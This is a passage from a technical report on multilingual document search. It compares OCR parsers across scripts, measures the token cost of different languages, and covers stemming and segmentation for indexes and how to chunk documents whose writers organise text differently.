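| PolyOCR-2.7B | 90.2 | 88.3 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 85.4 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.2 | 88.2 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 86.2 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.6 | 89.4 | 90.4 | 74.8 | 84.9 | 80.6 |
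| MonkeyOCRv2-B-Parsing | 84.5 | 90.7 | 87.2 | 71.9 | 80.1 | 80.8 |
| HunyuanOCR | 73.1 | 68.3 | 73.1 | 55.6 | 52.2 | 60.7 |
| OvisOCR2 | 90.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 69.9 | 57.0 | 15.1 |
| MinerU-2.5-VLM | 78.4 | 1.3 | 9.0 | 39.1 | 8.6 | 11.3 |

OvisOCR2 has the best English score in *PolyOCR-Venus* but scores 15.1 on Thai. Someone choosing a parser on English results alone could easily pick it. In the same comparison, MonkeyOCRv2-B-Parsing ranks first on Arabic but sixth or lower on English.

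Small score differences mean little, especially between papers. Liu and colleagues, who come from the group that built *MDPBench*, give PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 a score of 75.0, while both later papers give it 78.9. The gap can be much larger on other tests. On PureDocBench, which compares clean, degraded and real-world versions of the same pages, the same parser scores 46.6 overall in the benchmark's own paper, *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), and 65.4 in the report by Xia and colleagues. The settings probably differed between the papers, and an organisation's own settings may match neither.

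### *MORE*: 149 languages, a few pages each

*MORE*, presented in July 2026, covers 149 languages but has at most ten pages for each. Each page was picked at random from a different PDF collected from the web. The test leaves out Chinese and English, though it includes Cantonese and Wu Chinese.

In the main test, the parser gets one cropped piece of the page at a time, and people had already checked the position of every block. Text, formulas, tables, computer code, tables of contents (which the paper calls catalogs) and reading order each get a score, and the overall score is their plain average.

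The next table gives the overall scores by script group. "Sanskrit" is the paper's name for a group that includes Indian scripts, Thai, Khmer and Tibetan. "Chinese" also covers Japanese and Korean, and "Other" includes Greek, Hebrew, Georgian and Amharic.

| Parser | Latin | Cyrillic | Sanskrit | Arabic | Chinese | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanOCR | 95.5 | 91.5 | 71.9 | 84.7 | 94.7 | 82.0 |
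| dots.ocr | 91.5 | 89.6 | 64.9 | 81.3 | 91.8 | 84.1 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 93.0 | 89.1 | 63.3 | 77.3 | 89.0 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 91.4 | 88.6 | 70.7 | 80.0 | 80.4 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeekOCR | 90.4 | 85.7 | 58.7 | 75.7 | 89.9 | 74.2 |
| MinerU2.5 | 53.0 | 27.2 | 24.2 | 24.9 | 44.7 | 16.9 |

Every parser scored at least 20 points lower on the Sanskrit group than on Latin scripts. On text alone, the best score for that group was 63.1. These parsers are older than the leaders on *MDPBench*, but progress on *MDPBench* may not carry over to this group, which contains languages it doesn't test, such as Khmer, Burmese and Odia.

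### Why the two benchmarks disagree about HunyuanOCR

HunyuanOCR ranks first in *MORE* with 92.4 but scores 68.3 on *MDPBench*, behind more than ten other systems. *MORE* discloses that everyone who wrote it works for Tencent, which develops HunyuanOCR. That is a reason to look closely at the design, but the paper's second experiment shows a simpler explanation for most of the difference.

The parsers in that experiment received whole pages. HunyuanOCR's score fell from 92.4 to 76.1, and dots.ocr ranked first. The table compares the six parsers that both benchmarks tested under both conditions.

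| Parser | MORE, cropped pieces | MORE, whole pages | MDPBench, digital pages | MDPBench, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanOCR | 92.4 | 76.1 | 80.2 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 91.6 | 79.1 | 90.4 | 85.1 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 88.0 | 76.4 | 87.6 | 63.6 |
| dots.ocr | 84.3 | 80.7 | 88.8 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeekOCR | 82.9 | 77.0 | 80.7 | 42.2 |
| MinerU2.5 | 48.9 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 40.8 |

On clean whole pages the two benchmarks nearly agree, with HunyuanOCR fifth of the six in both. Photographs lower its *MDPBench* score further, from 80.2 on digital pages to 64.3. *MDPBench* has three photographs for every digital page, so the reported average is 68.3. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* also includes photographs, and it reports 53.6 for HunyuanOCR on clean pages and 32.0 on real-world ones.

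Cropping doesn't make the task easier for every parser. On tables, dots.ocr scored 39.8 with crops and 77.6 with whole pages. In *MDPBench*, dots.mocr scored 77.9 on whole Thai pages but got less than half the text right on cropped blocks of Thai text, with a normalised edit distance of 0.598. *MDPBench* attributes the poor result on crops to training mainly on full-page images. A test on crops can therefore rank a parser too high or too low for someone who will give it whole pages. It is the right test for a system that uses separate software to find the blocks and passes them to the parser one by one.

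The weighting also helped HunyuanOCR. In *MORE*, 73 blocks of code count as much as 8,221 blocks of text. On text alone, HunyuanOCR scored 93.8, behind Gemini 3 at 95.4 and dots.ocr at 94.5, so its lead comes from the other elements. Weighting affects the whole-page result too, where dots.ocr leads HunyuanOCR by 4.6 points overall. Those overall scores don't equal the average of the six element scores printed beside them, which would be 85.7 for dots.ocr and 84.3 for HunyuanOCR, a lead of 1.4 points.

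Both benchmarks also used parsers to draft reference transcriptions. *MORE* used HunyuanOCR and PaddleOCR-VL for tables and catalogs. *MDPBench* used dots.ocr, PaddleOCR-VL and Qwen3-VL, and switched to Gemini 3 Pro where those three disagreed most. People corrected the drafts, but if a corrector accepts a doubtful reading, the scores favour the parser that produced it. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

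For most organisations, the whole-page results are the better guide, and the *MDPBench* photograph column is the most relevant if customers send in phone photos. HunyuanOCR 1.5 scores 76.8 on *MDPBench*, 8.5 points higher than the earlier version.

### Hebrew, Urdu and Persian

Arabic is the only right-to-left language in *MDPBench*. *MORE* includes Hebrew, Urdu and Persian, but has only 10 blocks of text in Hebrew, 4 in Urdu and 31 in Persian. For reading order, it has 4 Hebrew pages, 3 Persian pages and none in Urdu.

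In Urdu, DeepSeekOCR came first with 70.5, followed by HunyuanOCR with 64.8 and dots.ocr with 53.8, but the test had only four blocks, so a single bad one could change the order. An Arabic score is not a safe substitute, because printed Urdu mostly uses Nastaliq, a sloping style in which the letters of a word descend towards the line, and looks quite different from most printed Arabic. For these languages, an organisation's own test will be better evidence than anything published.

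### Checking a parser on your own pages

The check needs someone who reads the language, for a day or two, and a short scoring script.

1. **Collect pages as they arrive.** Keep digital PDFs, scans and photographs in separate groups. Include pages with tables, two columns, and numbers or Latin names inside the text, and take enough in each group that one odd page doesn't decide the average.
2. **Check the text layer of the PDFs.** Count the share of characters in the expected script and run a language detector. Then compare the extracted text with OCR of the same page image. If they differ a lot, have the reader look at the page, and use OCR for that type of document if the text layer is at fault.
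3. **Transcribe the pages from the image.** Starting from a parser's draft is faster, but the corrector may leave some of its errors in place. If there is no time to start from nothing, use a draft from a parser that isn't in the comparison. Type right-to-left text normally, so that the computer stores it in reading order.
4. **Run at least two parsers on whole pages**, with the settings the real system will use.
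5. **Score each group separately.** Normalise both texts, then report one minus the normalised edit distance, the share of words that are exactly right, and the share of amounts, dates and names that are exactly right. In Thai, which has no spaces between words, compare a list of key terms in place of words.
6. **Read the ten worst pages and a few of the best.** Look for backwards lines, reversed ranges, columns in the wrong order, missing vowel signs and tone marks, false spaces, and letters from the wrong alphabet. Classify each error, because an ordering fault may take an afternoon to fix and a parser that can't read the script needs replacing.
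7. **Change a few words on purpose.** Alter one character in some names and codes in an editable document, make a page image from it, and see whether the parser copies the altered words or "corrects" them. If it corrects them, people should check any field where an exact spelling matters.

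## Testing the search index: word boundaries, inflection and token counts

A search can miss a page even when the parser has read it perfectly. Before storing a page, a search system splits the text into units (words for BM25, tokens for an embedding model), and it splits each query the same way. The default settings usually suit English, but in other languages they can split text in the wrong places without raising an error, so a tester has to inspect the units directly.

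### A Turkish query that finds nothing

Suppose a manager searches a set of Turkish contracts for "gecikme cezası" (delay penalty). One contract contains the answer: "Gecikmelerde uygulanacak cezalar yüzde ikiyi aşamaz" (penalties for delays may not exceed two per cent). BM25 compares whole words, and the query shares none with this sentence, so the sentence scores zero.

| Word in the query | Word in the sentence | Shared form |
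|---|---|---|
| gecikme (delay) | gecikmelerde = gecikme + ler (plural) + de (in) | gecikme |
| cezası = ceza (penalty) + sı (its) | cezalar = ceza + lar (plural) | ceza |

If the system removes the endings from both the documents and the query, both words match and the sentence gets a score.

Stemming reduces the inflected forms of a word to a common form by rule, without a dictionary. Lemmatisation replaces each word with its dictionary form. Morphological analysis splits a word into its root and affixes and labels each part, and many lemmatisers rely on it.

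Stemming is quick, but it fails when a word's root changes. In Estonian, "tuba" (room) becomes "toa" (of the room), and trimming endings can't turn one into the other. *GliLem* (2024) attributes stemmers' poor performance in Estonian to this kind of variation. A lemmatiser maps both forms to "tuba".

Arabic also attaches some words to the front of others. والعقد ("and the contract") consists of و (and), ال (the) and عقد (contract), so a search for عقد misses it. A stemmer can strip the first two parts, but the و at the start of وثيقة (document) belongs to the word. If the stemmer removes it there and keeps it in الوثيقة (the document), the index holds two forms that don't match. The plural of عقد is عقود, with an extra letter in the middle, and reducing it to the singular takes a dictionary or a morphological analyser.

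Lemmatisers make mistakes too. "Gecikme" can also mean "don't be late", and a two-word query gives the software little context. If it picks the verb for the query and the noun for the document, the match fails again.

### Thai and Japanese text without spaces

The Thai phrase สัญญาส่งมอบสินค้า means "contract for the delivery of goods". Software that splits text at spaces stores the whole phrase as one word, so a search for สินค้า (goods) doesn't match it. A segmenter, a program that finds word boundaries, splits it into สัญญา (contract), ส่งมอบ (deliver) and สินค้า, and the search succeeds. The segmenter also has to split queries and documents the same way. If it keeps ส่งมอบ whole in a query but splits it into ส่ง (send) and มอบ (hand over) in a document, the query won't match that word in the document.

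Some systems avoid dictionaries by indexing every pair of neighbouring characters. This finds more matches, some of them wrong. The Japanese 東京都 (Tokyo Metropolis) produces the pairs 東京 (Tokyo) and 京都 (Kyoto), so a search for Kyoto returns documents about Tokyo. A good segmenter splits 東京都 into 東京 and 都 (metropolis), which avoids the false match.

### How much the preparation helps

In *Retrieval or Representation?*, turning a single text-processing step on or off, such as Japanese segmentation or Arabic morphology, could change BM25's top-5 accuracy by more than 10 points. The best set-ups usually used only one or two of these steps.

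The benefit of lemmatisation also depends on how people phrase their questions. Polish has seven cases, but lemmatisation didn't help in *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026). BM25 ranked the right text first for 61.7% of questions with unprocessed words and 60.2% with lemmas. The questions came from examinations and quoted the statutes closely, so the word forms already matched. According to the paper, the result may not hold for questions that practitioners write freely. A tester who copies phrases from the documents into the test questions will probably underestimate how much lemmatisation helps.

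A lemmatiser also cannot connect two different words. *GreekBarRetrieval* (Beta, Chlapanis and colleagues, 2026) tested search over 6,308 articles of Greek law with 283 bar-exam questions that described cases in everyday language. BM25 found 36% of the relevant articles in its top 100 results. Of three ways of preparing the Greek text, the best two performed almost identically, and tuning k₁ and b brought only small gains. When a language model rewrote each question as a list of legal keywords, the share rose to 60%, and it reached 67% when the model could search for up to ten rounds. If the word forms match and BM25 still misses the passage, a difference in vocabulary is the more likely cause.

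### How embedding models cut words into tokens

Embedding models are trained on ordinary sentences, so they should receive the original text, not the stemmed version. Their own tokeniser then splits it into pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary.

Most tokenisers build their list of tokens by byte-pair encoding. The program starts with single bytes, finds the most common adjacent pair in its training text, and adds that pair to the list. It repeats this until the list is full, often at 100,000 to 260,000 entries. Common English words end up as single entries. A script that was rare in the training text gets few entries, so its words break into letters or even bytes. In UTF-8, the usual text encoding, a Devanagari letter takes three bytes and a basic Latin letter takes one.

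Tokenisers often cut words without regard to grammar. *Mecellem Models* (2026) gives the example of a Turkish verb form meaning "they are working", which has three grammatical parts: "çalış" (work), "ıyor" (ongoing action) and "lar" (plural). *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compared the cuts made by nine tokenisers with Hindi and Marathi words already divided into such parts. For every tokeniser, no more than 35% of the cuts inside words fell on a boundary between parts.

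### The same content takes more tokens in some languages

Arimbur and colleagues also counted tokens in 2,009 sentences professionally translated into the languages of India. The table shows how many tokens each language uses per English token, for the same sentences and tokeniser. Sarvam-30B is a model built for Indian languages, and GPT-5 uses the same tokeniser as GPT-4o. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how many of these sentences fit in a 256-token chunk.

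| Language | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B | Sentences per chunk (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.8 |
| Hindi | 4.78 | 4.43 | 1.57 | 1.31 | 6.2 |
| Urdu | 4.36 | 3.16 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 5.9 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 5.04 | 1.72 | 1.21 | 5.7 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 6.11 | 1.98 | 1.47 | 5.0 |
| Punjabi | 7.92 | 7.26 | 2.62 | 1.54 | 3.7 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 9.73 | 5.01 | 1.43 | 2.0 |
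| Santali | 12.76 | 8.93 | 13.72 | 1.81 | 0.7 |

GPT-4o's tokeniser has a much lower ratio than GPT-4's for Hindi and Tamil but a slightly higher one for Santali. Sarvam-30B's ratio is below 2 for every language in the table. Script is only part of the cause, since Mizo, which uses Latin letters, takes about twice as many tokens as English on every tokeniser in the study.

For languages outside India, *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compared versions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. On GPT-4o's tokeniser, the ratio was 6.8 for Amharic, 3.6 for Vietnamese and 3.1 for Yoruba. The Vietnamese figure may partly reflect how the text was stored. Unicode allows an accented letter to be one code or a letter followed by separate accents, and Qwen2.5's tokeniser, which joins the letter and its accents before counting, had a Vietnamese ratio of only 1.5.

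A language's token ratio to English can also fall because the tokeniser got worse at English. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) measured tokens per character, and the ratio for Thai fell from 3.9 on Claude 4.5 and 4.6 to 2.9 on Claude 4.7 and 4.8. But the number of English characters per token also fell, from 4.2 to 3.1. Dividing each ratio by the number of English characters per token gives about 0.93 tokens per Thai character on both tokenisers. To choose between models, a tester should compare token counts for the same Thai text and ignore the ratios.

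Very low token counts also need checking. Tucano, a Portuguese model, replaced up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts with a single "unknown" token, which made the token counts for those languages misleadingly low. An embedding model with this fault can't distinguish between the words it replaces with that token.

Token counts often vary less between languages with embedding models than with the older chat models in the table. In *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models*, IBM's Granite Embedding Team (2026) found that the tokeniser behind several popular embedding models, including bge-m3 and multilingual-e5, used 1.67 tokens per word in English, 1.61 in Hindi and 2.41 in Telugu. Tokens per word is a rougher measure than the ratio of token counts for translated sentences, because some languages pack more meaning into each word.

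### Chunk sizes, input limits and cost

Splitting documents into chunks of a fixed number of tokens remains common, according to *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval* (2025). With GPT-4o's tokeniser, a 256-token chunk holds almost ten English sentences but only two Odia sentences, so a rule and its exception may end up in different chunks.

This also changes how much evidence the answering model receives. Ten chunks of 256 tokens come to 2,560 tokens in any language, so the input price per question stays the same, but on GPT-4o a Hindi question gets about 64% as much evidence as an English one. Enlarging the Hindi chunks to hold the same content makes the evidence equal, but the retrieved text then costs 1.57 times as much. A multi-vector index also grows with the number of tokens.

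Arimbur and colleagues estimated that a support chatbot handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost 56,640 rupees a month in English, 89,145 in Hindi and 283,601 in Odia. They assumed 800 input and 400 output tokens per English chat and scaled both by each language's token ratio to English. The choice of model can affect cost more than the language does, since the estimated cost in English was 16 times as high on GPT-4o as on Sarvam 105B.

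The ratio also reduces how much text fits in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, divide the nominal window by the ratio. For Bengali on GPT-4o, 128,000 tokens divided by 1.56 leaves room for about as much content as 82,000 tokens of English. Their texts were Python lessons with English terms left in. Among the longer texts, the ratio was 1.50 overall and 1.79 for those written mostly in Bengali script. Bengali reports full of English product names will have a different ratio from reports purely in Bengali, so each company should measure its own.

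An embedding model may also cut off the end of a long chunk. The models in *Optimized Text Embedding Models and Benchmarks for Amharic Passage Retrieval* (Mekonnen, Alemneh and de Rijke, 2025) truncate passages at 512 tokens. The main Amharic model uses 1.46 tokens per word, so 512 tokens hold about 350 words. At 2.35 tokens per word, the rate the paper reports for the multilingual model Arctic Embed 2.0, they would hold only about 218. Newer models often have much higher limits, such as 32,768 tokens for the Granite R2 models. The limit is easiest to miss when the chunking software and the embedding model use different tokenisers, because a chunk that is within the limit by the software's count may exceed it by the model's.

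### Does heavy splitting make search worse?

Mekonnen and colleagues tested this on Amharic news, using headlines as queries and checking whether each model found the matching article. They scored each query as 1 divided by the rank of the matching article, or 0 if it was outside the top ten, and averaged the scores over all queries to get MRR@10.

| Model | Tokens per Amharic word | MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|
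| Amharic RoBERTa (110 million parameters) | 1.46 | 0.775 |
| Arctic Embed 2.0, multilingual (568 million) | 2.35 | 0.659 |
| gte-modernbert-base (149 million) | 13.80 | 0.019 |

The Amharic model split an eight-word example sentence into 12 tokens, while Arctic split it into 19. The researchers conclude that splitting words into too many pieces harms search.

The table alone can't show that. The model with 13.80 tokens per word is built on ModernBERT, whose developers trained it on English text and code, so it would probably have failed in Amharic with any tokeniser. The Amharic model had also been trained on headline-article pairs from the same news collection, and Arctic had not. When the researchers trained Arctic on those pairs, with no reported change to its tokeniser, its MRR@10 rose from 0.659 to 0.827, higher than the Amharic model's. On a second Amharic collection, the best multilingual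 model was slightly ahead even without such training. Missing Amharic training data therefore explains more of the gap than the tokeniser does, although the tokeniser may still contribute.

Studies of language models, which mostly don't test search, have the same difficulty. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on five subjects. Accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 comparisons, 24 of them statistically significant, but languages with many tokens per word also tend to have little training data. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), the lowest-scoring model had the tokeniser that split words least, though the trained models ranged only from 2.72 to 3.00 tokens per word. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) reached the conclusion given in its title.

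Splitting words at grammatical boundaries isn't a dependable fix either. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (2025) cites some research in which it was linked to better performance and several studies in which it didn't help. *Comparing Chunking and Embedding Strategies for Turkish RAG Systems* (Türkel, Korkmaz and Bayrak, 2026) found no measurable advantage for embedding models made for Turkish, a language whose suffixes should make the tokeniser matter.

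A token count several times higher than another model's is a good reason to suspect a model and test it early. A retrieval test on real questions should decide which model to use, because a 10% or 20% difference in token count is a poor basis for choosing.

### What to inspect in an index for a new language

Most search engines have a function that shows which terms they store for a given text. A speaker of the language can use it to check the index in a few hours. For BM25, the set-up in *NeuCLIRBench* (2025) is a reasonable starting point. It normalises the characters, segments the text with a tool for that language, and leaves out stemming for Chinese.

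| Inspect | How to check | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Segmenter | Read the stored terms for 20 sentences, including names and product codes | A whole Thai sentence stored as one term, or a surname cut in half |
| Word forms | List 50 pairs of forms that should match and 20 pairs of similar words that should not | "toa" and "tuba" stay separate, or two unrelated words get the same stem |
| Characters | Search for the same word typed in different ways | Accented letters stored as one code in the documents and as two in the query |
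| Diacritics | Search with and without them | A user omits Arabic vowel marks and finds nothing, or German "schon" (already) also returns "schön" (beautiful) |
| Stop words, the very common words that the index drops | Read the list with a speaker | An English list applied to Turkish, or a list that drops "not" |
| Tokens per page | Run 20 typical pages through the tokenisers of the embedding model and the answering model | Chunks longer than the embedding model's input limit |
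| Unknown tokens | Turn the tokens back into text and compare it with the original | Words missing from the result |

Turkish has a dotted and a dotless i, and the capital of ı is I. English lowercasing rules turn IŞIK (light) into "işik", which doesn't match "ışık", so the index needs Turkish rules. Stop-word removal fails when the system strips accents before it applies the stop-word list. The Turkish word "için" (for) becomes "icin", which isn't on the list, so it stays in the index.

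Queries must go through the same processing steps as documents. The tester should run a set of real questions through BM25 three times, with unprocessed words, with stemming and with lemmatisation, and keep the version that finds the most evidence pages, or the simplest one if there is a tie.

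## Splitting documents whose text is organised differently

A splitting method that works on English documents may work badly on Japanese or Arabic ones if their writers arrange information differently. If the conclusion comes last, or a sentence relies on a subject named two paragraphs earlier, the chunk with the answer may be hard to find or understand. No published study appears to have tested this by comparing chunking methods on matched documents in several languages. The concern is based on a disputed theory from language teaching and on experiments that each test part of the question.

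### Do languages order arguments differently?

Contrastive rhetoric, the study of how writing conventions differ between languages, began with Robert Kaplan's *Cultural Thought Patterns in Inter-Cultural Education* (1966), which analysed about 600 essays that foreign students had written in English. Kaplan concluded that English paragraphs develop in a straight line, usually from a topic statement to supporting examples. In his account, Arabic speakers built paragraphs from parallel statements joined by words like "and" and "but", Chinese and Korean speakers approached the subject indirectly, and French and Spanish speakers digressed more freely.

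In 1987 the linguist John Hinds distinguished writer-responsible from reader-responsible prose. English readers expect the writer to state the point and mark each step, while Japanese readers expect to work out more of the connections themselves. Hinds also described ki-shō-ten-ketsu, a four-part pattern that comes from Chinese poetry, as very common in Japanese prose. The writer introduces a topic, develops it, turns to something that seems only loosely related, and then draws the parts together. A business report in this form would put its recommendation at the end, right after an apparent change of subject.

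The evidence for such broad claims is weak. Kaplan's students were writing in a second language, so their essays are poor evidence of how Arabic or Korean professionals write in their own languages. A footnote limits the claim about indirectness to Chinese and Korean, although Japanese speakers wrote 135 of the essays, more than any other group. The Russian pattern rests on one translated paragraph about Khrushchev's fall from power. In a later chapter, *Contrastive Rhetoric*, Kaplan called the earliest work "significantly flawed", partly because it ignored differences between genres.

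Other critics objected that the theory stereotypes cultures and attributes to language what people learn at school. Jordan, in *Rhetoric's Outliers in Second Language Writing*, criticises a study that treated the four-part pattern as a mental template shared by Chinese speakers. The study's researchers had noted that Taiwanese schools emphasised such conventions when teaching Chinese texts, so readers may know the pattern from their lessons. Cahill (2003), in *The Myth of the "Turn" in Contrastive Rhetoric*, disputed that the third part is a digression. The claimed differences also do not divide neatly into East and West. *Digression and indirectness in Japanese writing* contrasts reader-friendly English prose with a more contemplative German tradition.

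For a search system, a document's type probably matters more than its language. A Japanese chemical safety data sheet has the same 16 sections as an English one, and neither looks much like a newspaper column in its own language. Testers should therefore check how the organisation's own documents are arranged rather than infer it from the language.

### How organisation could affect a search

Suppose a report gives its recommendation in the last paragraph. If the whole report is one chunk, the recommendation may have little influence on the chunk's vector, because many embedding models represent the start of a text better than the end. Short chunks mostly avoid this, since the last paragraph gets its own vector. But a chunk that reads "For these reasons the committee prefers the second option" doesn't describe the options.

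A splitter that relies on sentence boundaries in English can fail in other languages. Arabic writers often join clauses with و (and), so one sentence can run for most of a paragraph, and the splitter must either exceed its size limit or cut the sentence. Japanese sentences end in 。 and Hindi ones usually in ।, so a splitter that looks for a full stop followed by a space misses these endings. Thai normally uses no full stop, and a space can mark either the end of a sentence or a pause within it. When some common splitters find no sentence boundary, they cut at spaces instead. Japanese rarely has spaces, so they end up cutting words in half.

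Headings differ too. A splitter that recognises "Section 12" or "3.2" won't recognise 第12条 in a Japanese contract or المادة 12 in an Arabic one, both of which mean "Article 12". Japanese legal texts also refer back with 前項 ("the preceding paragraph"), which is useless if that paragraph is in another chunk.

### A chunk that nobody can understand alone

Japanese writers often leave out a subject that the reader can infer. Take a purchasing manual with these three sentences:

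仕入先は、納期に遅れる場合、購買部に連絡する。遅延が7日を超えた場合は、違約金を支払う。支払いがないときは、契約を解除できる。

Translated without adding subjects, the Japanese sentences read: "If the supplier will miss the delivery date, contacts the purchasing department. If the delay exceeds seven days, pays a penalty. If there is no payment, can cancel the contract." A Japanese reader understands from context that the supplier pays and the company can cancel.

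If the splitter cuts after the first sentence, the second chunk contains the whole rule on penalties but doesn't mention the supplier. When a manager asks when the supplier has to pay a penalty, BM25 matches 仕入先 (supplier) to the first chunk, which doesn't mention penalties. It matches 違約金 (penalty) to every chunk about penalties, including the second. If the company's sales manual says that the company pays customers a penalty after fourteen days, an embedding model may find the two rules almost equally similar to the question. The answering model could then give the manager the wrong number of days, and nothing in the chunk would reveal the mistake.

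Arabic also drops subject pronouns, but its verbs show person, gender and number. These don't always identify the subject, because يدفع ("he pays") fits both المورد (the supplier) and المشتري (the buyer), which are both masculine. English requires a subject, but "it pays a penalty" is no clearer when the supplier's name is in another chunk, so the problem exists in every language. It is plausibly worse in Japanese, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

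A common remedy is to add the document title and headings to the start of each chunk. With "Purchasing manual: suppliers' late deliveries" in front, the second chunk would contain the missing word and resemble the sales rule less closely. Another common remedy is to search small chunks but pass the whole surrounding section to the answering model. This helps the model interpret a chunk, but only if the search has found it.

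### What PosIR shows about late answers

An answer can be far from the start only in a long document, so a test that ignores length can't distinguish a model that performs badly on text late in a document from one that performs badly on long documents. In *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built PosIR to separate the two.

Researchers collected English and Chinese documents from 31 fields. A language model read each document and wrote questions about its first, middle or final third, then marked the exact passage that answered each one. To check each passage, the researchers deleted it and kept the question only if the document's relevance score fell. They then machine-translated the English set into eight more languages, for a total of 421,708 questions.

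They sorted the questions into four groups by document length, in steps of 512 tokens. Within each group, they divided the documents into 20 positions from start to end and averaged nDCG@10 for the questions whose answers lay at each position. The Position Sensitivity Index (PSI) compares the worst position with the best:

PSI = 1 − lowest score / highest score

A model that scores 0.60 at its best position and 0.30 at its worst has a PSI of 0.5. A PSI of 0 means position does not affect the score.

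Across ten embedding models, the average PSI was 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens and 0.41 for those of 1,537 to 2,048 tokens. Most models did worse when the answer came later in the document, but NV-Embed-v2 did better. Leaderboard results did not reliably predict performance on long documents. KaLM-Embedding-12B had the best *MMTEB* retrieval score of the ten, but its nDCG@10 on the longest documents was 0.28, against 0.55 for inf-retriever-v1.

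The next table gives the PSI for the longest documents. The last row is calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Model | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-multilingual-base | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
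| inf-retriever-v1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average of all ten models | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The Arabic, Korean, Russian and German documents are translations from English and keep the English order, so the gap between them and English must have a cause other than how writers in those languages organise text. The last row therefore doesn't show that these models struggle with how Arabic writers organise text.

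Length explains part of the gap between Arabic and English. Zeng and colleagues grouped translated documents by the length of the English original, and the Arabic versions are about 1.6 times as long in tokens, so the design controls for length within a language but not between languages. Length can't explain the whole gap, because two models had a higher PSI on Arabic documents whose originals had 513 to 1,024 tokens than on the longest English documents, which would usually be longer than these Arabic ones. The PSI was 0.58 in Arabic and 0.38 in English for gte-multilingual-base, and 0.51 and 0.40 for bge-m3. These two models probably represent late text less well in Arabic than in English.

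PSI is also a ratio, so a model with low scores can have a high PSI after a small drop. NV-Embed-v2 reached the maximum PSI of 1.00 on the longest Arabic documents, where it was failing at every position, with an nDCG@10 of 0.002.

Chinese is the only language besides English for which PosIR has native documents, and its average PSI was higher (0.40 against 0.32 for English). But the two sets come from different sources, and the instructions to the question-writing model largely determined where the answers appeared, so PosIR can't show where Chinese writers usually put their main point. It gives a good reason to keep chunks under about 512 tokens, especially with a model like gte-multilingual-base in Arabic or Korean.

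### What discourse parsing adds

Discourse parsing identifies how the parts of a text relate, for example that one sentence gives the reason for another. A splitter with this information could keep "therefore" in the same chunk as the reason before it. DISRPT, a competition in which research teams test their systems on common data, has covered three such tasks: dividing a text into small units, finding connectives such as "but", and classifying the relation between two units. *DisCoDisCo at the DISRPT2021 Shared Task* (Gessler, Behzad and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that beat the best 2019 results on the first two tasks.

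DISRPT is less useful for comparing languages. Its datasets follow several annotation schemes, some of which describe a whole text as a tree while others label only pairs of neighbouring passages. *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (2025) lists 14 English datasets but only one each for Czech, Basque and Persian. German has two, which apply different schemes to the same collection of newspaper commentaries. A low score in Persian could reflect the scheme, the type of text or the amount of training data as easily as the way Persian writers organise prose. The tasks don't involve search, so a good score doesn't show that the splits would help anyone find an answer.

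*DiscoTrack* (2025), which tests how well language models follow the links between sentences, takes its lists of connectives for each language from DISRPT. A tester could use such a list to count the chunks that start with a word like "however" or "therefore". This would roughly show how often the splitter separates a statement from the text it depends on.

### Comparisons of chunking methods

The largest comparison of chunking methods so far, *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026), tested 36 methods in six subject areas with five embedding models (1,080 combinations), but it did not vary language. Methods that followed a document's structure or adapted to its content often beat fixed-size chunks. Other comparisons each cover a single language. For example, Türkel and colleagues compared methods in Turkish, and *Investigating the Role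 of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared uniform chunks with section-based ones in German.

*Application Of Large Language Models For The Extraction Of Information* (2025), a study of search over technical documents about particle accelerators, comes closest to a two-language test. Chunks of 800 characters did better than chunks of 1,600 or 2,000, and splitting by paragraph gave no clear gain. German questions did worse than English ones. Translating the German chunks into English improved results considerably for German questions and also improved them for English ones. Translation leaves the order of a chunk's content much the same, so the improvement suggests that the embedding model handled German text poorly. The study gives little evidence on whether German documents need a different splitting method, because it reports its findings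 on chunk size and language separately.

### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment needs documents with the same content that native writers have organised in their own way. Research cited in Kaplan's later chapter did this on a small scale by having children tell the story of the same wordless picture book in their own languages. An English-speaking child used one short sentence to describe a deer throwing a boy into a pond, "he tips him off over a cliff into the water". A Hebrew-speaking child told it in steps: the deer ran, reached a cliff and stopped, and the boy and his dog fell.

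Employee handbooks would be a suitable equivalent, because most of them cover notice periods, sick pay and overtime.

1. Collect handbooks by native writers in, say, English, German, Japanese and Arabic. Have professionals translate the English ones into the other three languages.
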